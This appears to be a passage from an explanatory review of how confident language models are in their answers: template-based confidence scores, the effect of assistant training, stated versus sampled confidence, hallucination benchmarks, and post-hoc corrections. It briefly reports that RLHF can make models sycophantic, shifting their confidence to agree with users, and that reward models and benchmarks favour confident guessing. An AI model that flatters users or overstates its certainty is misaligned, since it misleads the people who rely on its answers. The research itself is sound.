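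Write $\tilde{y}_i$ for the answer from template $i$, $c_i$ for its base confidence and $\hat{y}$ for the answer that the rule keeps. The average score and the agreement score are

$$C_{\text{Average}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}(\tilde{y}_i = \hat{y})\, c_i \qquad\qquad C_{\text{Agreement}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}(\tilde{y}_i = \hat{y})$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the template's answer matches the kept answer, and 0 otherwise. The average score therefore falls when templates disagree and when the model has low confidence in the kept answer. The agreement score is the share of templates that gave that answer.

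The third score uses entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. For each different answer $y$, let $s(y)$ be the average base confidence of the templates that gave it. Dividing by the total turns these averages into probabilities:

$$q(y) = \frac{s(y)}{\sum_{y'} s(y')} \qquad\qquad C_{\text{Entropy}} = 1 - \left(-\sum_{y} q(y) \log q(y)\right)$$

Suppose four templates say that Balach Marri died in Afghanistan, with confidences of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and the fifth says Iran with a confidence of 0.5. (The confidences are invented.) The rule keeps Iran. These are the scores for both answers, using natural logarithms:

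| Answer kept | Average | Agreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran (least confident) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Afghanistan (most common) | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The entropy score is the same in both rows because it doesn't depend on which answer the rule keeps. It also ignores how many templates produced each answer. If all five templates agree, the score is 1, even if the confidence was only 0.2 for each. The score can also be negative (−0.10 for three equally weighted answers), so it can't be a probability of being right.

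A confidence score can do well on the usual measures even if it doesn't depend on the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. A score based only on the question's difficulty had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. Similarly, one real method trains a small classifier to predict, from a model's internal state before it writes an answer, whether it will answer correctly. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, this method had an average ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.82, but its confidence did not change when the answer's meaning did. Users can use such scores to identify questions the model is likely to get wrong, but not to choose between two answers to the same question.

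The agreement score depends on the answer, but it is the same for any two answers that appear equally often. If two templates produce Afghanistan, two produce Iran and one produces Pakistan, Afghanistan and Iran both get 0.4.

### Averaging beats counting

The average score has the lowest Brier score for nearly every model that Kissling and colleagues tested. These are their results for seven models:

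| Model | Brier: base | Brier: average | Brier: agreement | Brier: entropy | ACE: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opt-125m | 0.241 | 0.130 | 0.273 | 0.159 | 0.116 |
| opt-6.7b | 0.187 | 0.110 | 0.191 | 0.163 | 0.024 |
| gemma-7b | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.124 | 0.144 | 0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (tuned) | 0.130 | 0.076 | 0.110 | 0.316 | 0.048 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (tuned) | 0.155 | 0.095 | 0.153 | 0.320 | 0.034 |
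| bert-base-cased | 0.367 | 0.205 | 0.338 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.332 | 0.151 | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.116 |

Agreement alone is a poor confidence score. For the OPT models in the table, it is worse than base confidence from a single template. A small model can easily give the same wrong answer to several templates. If three out of five agree, the score is 0.6, far too high for a model that is right 16% of the time. The average score is lower because it multiplies agreement by the model's confidence.

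Agreement still helps identify correct answers. In the January version, accuracy on the answered questions was about 20 percentage points higher when the model answered only if all five templates agreed than when it needed just two to agree, except for XLM-RoBERTa-large. The main problem with the agreement score is therefore its overall level, which a correction could change.

The entropy score gives the lowest ACE for most of the masked models, but it does very badly for the newer causal models. Its ACE is 0.172 for gemma-7b and 0.433 for Llama-3.1-8B, although the two models have similar errors on the other scores. A difference in how the researchers calculated the score might explain this gap better than a difference between the models.

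The average score cannot exceed the mean base confidence over the five templates, because every disagreement counts as zero. It would therefore reduce an overconfident model's calibration error to some extent even if the disagreements were random, as margin confidence would. But it lowers confidence most where the wording changes the answer, which a uniform reduction would not do.

### What the selection rule does to the score

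In the example above, most people would want the method to return Afghanistan. The rule instead returns Iran, a poor answer, with a score of 0.10, which may be an accurate estimate of the chance that Iran is correct.

Suppose a test contains many facts like this one. The common answer is right 60% of the time, the odd one out is right 10% of the time, and some third answer is right in the remaining cases. The two ways of choosing then give these results:

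| Answer kept | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Score of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident | 0.10 | 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Most common | 0.64 | 60% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The first method has a much lower (better) Brier score, even though nine in ten of its answers are wrong. Neither method beats giving every answer the same confidence, equal to that method's accuracy, so the first method's lower score comes entirely from its answers being more predictably wrong.

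Measuring how much this matters on BEAR would require the accuracy of the answers that the rule keeps, but Kissling and colleagues tabulate accuracy only as an average over all templates. The kept answers are probably less accurate than that average, since models tend to be right less often when they are less confident. The rule can make a difference only where the five templates do not all agree, which for gpt2-xl is 84% of the facts.

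The January version does compare the average score under several selection rules. These are the Brier scores, with base confidence from a single template for comparison:

| Model | Single template | Most confident answer | At least two agree | Least confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opt-125m | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.147 | 0.130 |
| opt-6.7b | 0.187 | 0.189 | 0.144 | 0.110 |
| gemma-7b | 0.133 | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.083 |
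| bert-base-cased | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.205 |
| roberta-base | 0.387 | 0.206 | 0.196 | 0.162 |

Averaging helps the small models a great deal under every rule. It doesn't help gemma-7b or opt-6.7b when the method keeps the most confident answer. Gemma-7b's score improves by 0.050 when the method keeps the least confident answer, but by only 0.019 with a plurality vote, which keeps the most common answer as long as at least two templates agree. More than half of its reported gain therefore depends on the choice of rule.

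Kissling and colleagues attribute the poor results for the most confident answer to the models' overconfidence. That may be part of the reason, but each rule also keeps a different set of answers, with a different accuracy, so the columns differ in more than confidence.

When too few templates agree, the voting method gives no answer and the fact counts as having no error, so a stricter vote lowers the Brier score simply by leaving more facts unanswered. Requiring all five templates to agree gives gpt2-xl an excellent-looking score of 0.037, but the model answers only 16% of the facts under this rule. If the unanswered facts enter the average as zeros, its score on the facts it answers is about 0.23. The same calculation raises gemma-7b's score from 0.026 to about 0.065.

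The larger models' average scores are informative even under the rule that keeps the least confident answer. For gemma-7b, a constant confidence could match the score of 0.083 only if the kept answers were right less than about 9% or more than about 91% of the time, and neither is plausible. The case is much weaker for opt-125m, whose score of 0.130 is about what a constant would get at the model's average accuracy of 15.6%. If only 12% of the kept answers are right, the constant would score 0.106, and the average score would be a worse probability estimate than the constant. For bert-base-cased, the average score does worse than the constant unless the kept answers are right at least 29% of the time, far above the model's average of 18%.

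### Adding up the probabilities instead

In *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023) pool paraphrases by adding up the probabilities that each answer receives over 30 prompts. They keep the answer with the highest total, rather than the least confident answer, and its confidence is its share of the total for all answers. In the Balach Marri example, Afghanistan would win with a total of 3.2 against 0.5, and its confidence would be 0.86 if there were no other candidates.

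They tested this on 12,500 Wikidata facts with seven T5 and related models, which use an encoder to process the question and a decoder to generate the answer. A program paraphrased each question by swapping in synonyms, translating it into another language and back, or deleting common words. When asked what continent Para District is on, the largest T5 model answered "Africa" to the original wording, but pooling across the paraphrases gave the correct answer, "South America".

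The plots for four models showed fewer confident errors after pooling. These plots are only rough evidence about calibration, because the researchers rescaled the confidences to a maximum of 1 before comparing them. Accuracy rose for three of the seven models and fell for the others, including the largest T5.

Bad paraphrases caused much of the harm. The model gave 18 different answers to the 30 prompts asking where the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer is buried. It answered "Erlangen, Germany" to seven prompts and the correct "Heidelberg" to only four. One back-translation turned the question into "Where are the goodly places?", and the model answered "Mount of Olives". When Kamoda and colleagues used GPT-3 to write the paraphrases and removed one relation that was hard to reword, pooling improved the accuracy of every T5 model except the largest.

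The same problem could affect the scores on BEAR. If one of the five templates is misleading, disagreement may come from bad wording rather than the model's uncertainty about the fact. The rule that keeps the least confident answer would be especially vulnerable because a strange sentence may well produce both a wrong answer and low confidence.

### Adding "possibly" or "certainly"

Kissling and colleagues also tested whether words that express doubt lower a model's confidence. They added "possibly" or "certainly" to statements, as in "Balach Marri possibly died in Afghanistan", or put "I'm 25% confident that" in front, varying the percentage from 0% to 100%. They then computed base confidence as usual.

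In the January version, "possibly" raised the average ACE of the 16 models slightly, by 0.006, although the researchers had expected it to reduce overconfidence. "Certainly" raised ACE for every model, by 0.021 on average, and the numerical phrases raised it by 0.022 to 0.032. The number in the phrase made little difference, with an average increase of 0.029 for "0% confident" and 0.023 for "100% confident".

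"Possibly" lowered ACE for the three largest models, gemma-7b, opt-6.7b and gemma-2b, but only by 0.004 to 0.014. Their calibration curves moved in the expected directions, with less overconfidence after "possibly" and more after "certainly". In the October revision, "possibly" helps more consistently. The finding that doubt makes calibration worse therefore doesn't hold in general, though there is less reason to expect the other phrases to help.

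The phrases also made the models less accurate in nearly every case. The largest drop was 15 percentage points, for gemma-7b with "I'm 25% confident that". Its ACE rose by only 0.020, so if the model was still overconfident throughout, the phrase lowered its average confidence by about 13 points, slightly less than the drop in accuracy.

This test makes it hard to tell whether a model has understood the phrase. Every candidate statement contains the same phrase, so confidence changes only if the phrase affects some candidates more than others. A model that took "I'm 0% confident that Balach Marri died in ..." literally should rank places where he did not die higher, so understanding the sentence would lower its accuracy.

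The idea of inserting such phrases comes from *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), which added 50 different expressions to trivia questions. For example, a prompt might read "What is the capital of France? I think it's". Across four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after expressions of doubt and 40% after expressions of certainty. On capital cities, its accuracy was 14% with "We realize it's" and 100% with many other phrases. The difference between doubt and certainty was smaller with GPT-4. On one set of trivia questions, its accuracy was 82% after hedges such as "I think" and 79% after phrases such as "I'm certain".

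Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in a public collection of training text. On its question-and-answer websites, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who know the answer often phrase it politely. A model that has learned this pattern may be less likely to produce a good answer after a confident phrase.

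Numerical expressions of confidence have similar problems. Accuracy usually peaked when the phrase gave a confidence between 70% and 90%, then dropped at 100%. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%" from the same websites, 44 were negated, as in "not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed complete certainty. These patterns make it plausible that models respond to the contexts in which a phrase usually appears rather than to its literal meaning. They are weaker evidence about BEAR, whose statements appear without a preceding question or a surrounding forum post.

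## What does training a model as an assistant do to its confidence?

A user can ask a chat model how sure it is of an answer. If it replies "Kampala, 90%", researchers can test two kinds of confidence. The first is the probability the model gives to "Kampala", which they read from its token probabilities or estimate by sampling. The second is its stated confidence, the written 90%. The two can differ widely because the model generates the number like any other text, writing "90" because such a number is likely at that point or because training rewarded numbers like it. A model could answer "Kampala" in 100 samples out of 100 and state 60% every time.

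Most comparisons find that training a model as an assistant makes its probabilities overconfident, but their results differ on which stage of the training causes this.

### What the training rewards

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in two stages. Instruction tuning trains it on instructions paired with good responses, using the same log loss as pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

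Log loss rewards calibration, but the reward in RLHF does not. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, point out that the RLHF reward encourages a model to concentrate its probability on the preferred answer. Suppose that, on a group of questions, a model gives its first choice a probability of 0.6 and its second choice 0.4, and each choice is right that often. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that samples according to these probabilities earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average. A model that always gives its first choice earns 0.6, so the reward is highest for a model with a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 60%.

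In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If $p(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its average reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, the best compromise is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of the first choice in the example rises from 0.6 to about 0.92. The model still prefers the same answer, and it is still surer on the questions where it was surer before. Such training could therefore ruin calibration while leaving discrimination intact. Real reward models also score tone, length and much else, so the effect is less regular in practice.

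### Probabilities before and after

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the model's ECE was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after post-training. Kalai and colleagues reprint the report's two calibration charts as evidence that base models are calibrated and that reinforcement learning can change this. The comparison covers one model, and the only possible answers were the letters A to D. An ECE of 0.074 is also small compared with most of the errors on BEAR.

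Assistants from the same developer can differ greatly in calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that on US medical licensing questions, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues, who found that Pythia was well calibrated on ordinary text, also studied assistant training by tuning LLaMA-7B separately on two sets of instructions. Alpaca has 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model wrote from 175 human-written tasks, and OpenAssistant has about 11,000 that volunteers wrote. The researchers took equal-sized samples from the two sets and trained on each sample for three passes.

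Instruction tuning generally worsened calibration on ordinary text, names and MMLU, while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Training on Alpaca worsened it most. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because Alpaca's examples are too similar, and when the responses are plotted by meaning, Alpaca's cluster together while OpenAssistant's spread out. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the comparison covers only two datasets, which differ in many other ways. Calibration worsened much less when they used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on.

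Feedback training on top of the Alpaca model did no significant further harm, but this result is weaker than it sounds because GPT-4, rather than people, ranked the responses. This stage also used LoRA, which had already limited the damage from instruction tuning, so the feedback training may have been harmless because it changed the model so little.

Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with instruction tuning, and one with both instruction tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Their theory predicts this result because pretraining and instruction tuning both use log loss and DPO does not.

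The two studies can be reconciled because log loss favours calibration only on text like the training examples, and only until the model starts to overfit them. On MMLU, Zhu and colleagues' model was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after one pass through OpenAssistant, then got worse on later passes. That looks like overfitting to a small dataset, which a careful developer can avoid. Training on reward does not favour calibration in the way log loss does.

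*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It trained Qwen3-4B, an assistant already trained with reinforcement learning, in three ways on the same data. Supervised training with log loss gave an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without improving the confidence itself. But the training data included exercises in judging answers, so the good result for supervised training is weak evidence about ordinary instruction tuning.

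Moore and colleagues, whose comparison of fifteen base models with their tuned versions has the widest coverage, also found worse calibration after tuning. They measured only the start and end of the process, so their results can't show which stage is responsible. Tuning also doesn't lead to overconfidence under every score, since the tuned Qwen3.5-9B was underconfident on the test with four options.

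### Asking the model for a number

If assistant training distorts a model's probabilities, the confidence it states in its output might be a better guide to whether its answer is correct. Tian and colleagues tested this on five assistants with 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science questions (SciQ) and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. They estimated each model's probabilities by sampling ten answers per question and using another language model to identify answers with the same meaning. To measure stated confidence, they had the model generate one or more guesses, each with a probability, and counted the most probable guess as its answer.

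Each cell below gives the ECE for sampled confidence, for stated confidence with one guess, and for stated confidence with four guesses:

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
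| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

Tian and colleagues say in their summary that ECE often fell by about 50%. With a single guess, the reduction was that large only on TriviaQA, and only for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2. On the other two datasets, a single guess helped little, and it made Claude 1's calibration worse on both. Most of the gain there came from making the model list four guesses, which probably lowers confidence because the model has to divide the probability among them.

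A lower ECE also doesn't mean that stated confidence is more informative. Tian and colleagues used temperature scaling to correct the general level of each score, then computed Brier scores. On TriviaQA, sampled confidence did better than a single stated guess for four of the five models, including GPT-4 (0.077 against 0.084). Stated confidence did better for four of the five on SciQ and for all five on TruthfulQA. Sampling should fail on TruthfulQA, because a model that has learned a misconception will repeat it in every sample.

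Stating confidence in words worked about as well as stating it in numbers. In one version, the model chose from phrases such as "Almost certain" and "Likely", and the researchers converted these to probabilities using a survey of 123 people. ChatGPT's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.062 with phrases and 0.068 with numbers.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, reached a much gloomier conclusion. They asked five models for an answer and a confidence on eight sets of questions about arithmetic, dates, counting, sports, law and ethics, among other things. Most of the stated values lay between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. These are the averages:

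| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

Even GPT-4's stated confidence was only somewhat better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The choice of questions may explain much of the disagreement. If a model states about 90% confidence whatever the question, it will look well calibrated on trivia it mostly gets right and badly calibrated on arithmetic it mostly gets wrong. Tian and colleagues' results show this pattern, with an ECE for GPT-4 of 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.350 on TruthfulQA. Shen saw the same pattern when comparing model sizes.

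Xiong and colleagues also found sampling more useful than Tian and colleagues did. For GPT-3.5 on five of the sets, confidence stated after written reasoning had an average ECE of 0.250 and an AUROC of 0.564. Agreement among five samples had an ECE of 0.187 and an AUROC of 0.730. Asking once for several guesses gave 0.178 and 0.652, so both studies found that listing alternatives lowers the calibration error.

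For GPT-4, the prompt with the most consistent advantage showed the model its answer in a separate chat, as a "possible answer", and asked how likely it was to be correct. A later finding may explain why. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports, in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's summary, that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. But having the user supply the answer also carries a risk. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that RLHF can increase sycophancy, in which a model shifts its confidence to agree with the user.

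### Reasoning before the answer

Many assistants now write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes what a token probability measures. Once a model has written "so the total is 42", it will give "42" a probability close to one as the final answer, even if the steps before it were doubtful. That probability doesn't reflect the chance that the model would have reasoned its way to a different answer. To measure this uncertainty, a researcher has to sample the whole response many times and compare the final answers.

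Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration in tuned models as well as base models. Tuned models that reasoned were poorly calibrated on mathematics, like the base models. These tuned models were underconfident on school problems and overconfident on harder, competition-level ones. On the two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, no combination of model type and response style was mostly underconfident.

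Among the overconfident combinations, Nakkiran and colleagues saw little relationship between accuracy and calibration error, except that the error can't exceed one minus the accuracy.

Tian and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not help the calibration of stated confidence, but it slightly lowered ChatGPT's error on all three sets of questions when both versions asked for the confidence in a second message. Reasoning seems to hurt in their main comparison, where ChatGPT's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.110 with reasoning and 0.068 without. But in that comparison only the version with reasoning used a second message, which alone raised the error. Without reasoning, asking in a second message gave an ECE of 0.131.

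The improvement in calibration may have come only from better answers. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 with written reasoning solved 93.6% of a set of school maths problems and stated 100% confidence on every one. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064, but its confidence couldn't help identify the mistakes because it was the same for right and wrong answers.

### Reward models that prefer confident answers

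Models may learn to state high confidence from human writing, as Xiong and colleagues suggest. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) investigated whether feedback training was a cause. They first compared two assistants with their versions from before feedback training, asking each to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The earlier versions gave a range of ratings, while the later ones mostly gave ratings at the top of the scale.

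They then tested reward models on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. They added a line to each response giving a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When the two responses were identical except for this line, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the high score. High confidence is appropriate for a good response, but the models showed the same preference when the response was bad. When the better response had a low score and the worse one had a high score, the reward models picked the worse response much more often than before.

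Across six question sets, ordinary feedback training raised ECE and lowered AUROC compared with instruction tuning alone, while accuracy generally improved. Leng and colleagues also retrained the reward model to prefer low confidence on bad responses. Feedback training with this reward model produced better calibration than training with the ordinary one, which is good evidence that the reward affects calibration.

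It is less clear that a reward model's bias toward high confidence scores causes the overconfidence of ordinary assistants. In Leng and colleagues' standard training run, no prompt asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had few scores to reward. The assistant may have learned to sound sure in general, which then carried over to its scores. Testing that would require responses that differ in tone rather than in an attached score.

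### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers measure progress. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model as the grader and may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains errors. Developers who want high scores will therefore favour models that always guess.

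Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and to take off $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. With a chance $p$ of being right, the expected score of a guess is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. For a model that is 30% sure, the sums are:

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score of guessing | Better choice |
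|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.30 | Guess |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.07 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | "I don't know" |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | "I don't know" |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

School exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers in this way. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the scoring rule, because without it a model has no information about how cautiously to answer. They also want the rule used in the main benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test would have little effect if every prominent leaderboard still rewarded guessing.

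The argument explains well why assistants seldom decline to answer, but it explains less about their calibration. Under ordinary grading, a model gains from guessing when it is 30% confident, but it gains nothing from claiming to be 90% sure. It could guess every time, label such guesses "30%", and be both top of the leaderboard and perfectly calibrated. Something else must turn guessing into overconfidence, such as graders who mark down hedged answers, or training on a right-or-wrong reward, which concentrates the probabilities as in the earlier example.

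### Leading models in late 2026

Few calibration errors have been published for the leading models, partly because the public reports for recent models mostly omit them. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, is an exception among prominent benchmarks. Scale AI, which runs its leaderboard, ranks models by accuracy but also computes a calibration error from their stated confidence. This is a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than in ECE.

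BestHub's *Why Leading AI Models Flunk the New ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’ Benchmark* gives early root-mean-square calibration errors of 89% for GPT-4o and more than 70% for models trained to reason. An error of 89% is possible only if the average gap between confidence and accuracy is at least 79 points, so GPT-4o must have been very confident in almost all its answers even though nearly all of them were wrong. Those models are now old, and the organisers had favoured questions that the models of the time got wrong, which exaggerates overconfidence. ConfidenceBench's Brier scores are a better guide to newer commercial models, and they ranged from good to worse than blind guessing.

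Developers more often publish a hallucination rate, but these rates need careful interpretation. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra in September. The model's reported hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copies and 2% in copies from later the same day. The rate reported for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to give its best estimate of performance.

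The most detailed independent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. A model may decline to answer. The firm's hallucination rate is the share of questions a model did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions not answered correctly}}$$

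In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) has the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and for two Google models:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
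| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Models of similar standing therefore behave very differently when they do not know the answer. The 59% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra excludes the questions the model got right, so it does not mean that most of the model's answers are wrong.

The hallucination rate also isn't a measure of calibration error, and a model with a far higher rate can be better calibrated. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, one model gets 700 right, gets 177 wrong and declines 123. Its hallucination rate is 59%, because it gave wrong answers to 177 of the 300 questions it didn't get right. About 80% of the answers it gives are correct, so if its stated confidence is always 80%, it is almost perfectly calibrated. A second model gets 300 right, gets 28 wrong and declines 672, for a rate of 4%. If its stated confidence is 100% on every question it answers, it is overconfident by about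 9 points.

A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Artificial Analysis avoids this problem with a net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines to answer. This is the same rule as Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 1, so a guess raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The imaginary models above would score 52 and 27, which puts the frequent guesser well ahead because it knows so much more. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. By the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached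 44.

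## Can overconfidence be corrected after training?

Overconfidence is often easy to reduce after training. A developer collects some of the model's answers, already marked right or wrong, and fits a formula that maps the model's confidence to its accuracy. On similar questions, the adjusted confidence can then match accuracy closely, but it is usually no better than the original confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

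### Dividing the scores by a temperature

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest correction, temperature scaling. It divides every candidate's score by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. This is what it does to the four capitals from the earlier example:

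| Temperature | Kampala | Bandar Seri Begawan | Thimphu | Buenos Aires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Kampala remains the most probable answer at every temperature, so accuracy doesn't change. To choose $T$, the developer sets aside some questions with known answers and picks the value with the lowest log loss on them. This takes a fraction of a second because there is only one number to fit.

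On an image classifier with 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A far more flexible method, which fits a matrix of numbers, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-out images. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples and the later ones come from the same source.

Kissling and colleagues apply the softmax without a fitted temperature, so the calibration errors they report on BEAR are for uncorrected scores. Fitting one temperature per model might remove much of that error.

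### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling starts from one confidence per answer, $c$, and converts it to log odds, $z = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$. It then fits two numbers, a slope $a$ and a shift $b$:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that, with two classes, temperature scaling is the special case in which $b$ is zero.

Isotonic regression adjusts confidence without assuming a particular curve. It sorts the answers by confidence, groups them, and replaces each group's confidence with its accuracy. If accuracy falls as confidence rises from one group to the next, the method merges those groups and uses their combined accuracy. For example, if two groups of equal size have confidences of 0.6 and 0.7 but accuracies of 45% and 35%, both get a new confidence of 0.40.

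The invented test from the section on metrics shows the difference. The model gave 50 answers at 0.9, of which 60% were right, and 50 at 0.6, of which 40% were right. If each method works from that single confidence and fits the same 100 answers, the results are:

| Correction | 0.9 becomes | 0.6 becomes | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Temperature ($T$ = 6.9) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
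| Platt ($a$ = 0.45, $b$ = −0.59) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Isotonic | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |

Without a shift term, temperature scaling can move a single confidence score toward 0.5 but never past it, which is a serious limit for a model that is usually wrong. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted corrections to the stated confidence of small assistants on half the answers and tested them on the other half. On the factual questions of PopQA, the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.568 to 0.302 with temperature scaling, 0.075 with isotonic regression and 0.008 with Platt scaling. A constant confidence of 0.5 would give an ECE of 0.302 for a model that is right about 20% of the time, so temperature scaling had probably reached its limit. On MMLU, where the ECE was only 0.176 before correction, temperature scaling did slightly better than Platt scaling (0.021 against 0.026).

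Temperature scaling can lower confidence much further when every candidate answer has a score, as on BEAR. A high temperature then pushes confidence toward $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of candidates, so the limit is less than 0.02 with 60 candidates.

The ECE of 0.008 is weak evidence that the confidence scores are useful, because Platt scaling can achieve a low ECE by setting the slope close to zero, which gives every answer nearly the same confidence. This comparison reports only ECE, so it can't show whether this happened.

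*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that Platt scaling and isotonic regression could both correct even high ECE on mathematical questions when answers marked as correct or incorrect were available. Isotonic regression often reduced ECE more.

None of these methods can make a score separate correct answers from incorrect ones if it didn't already. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can create ties but can't otherwise change the order.

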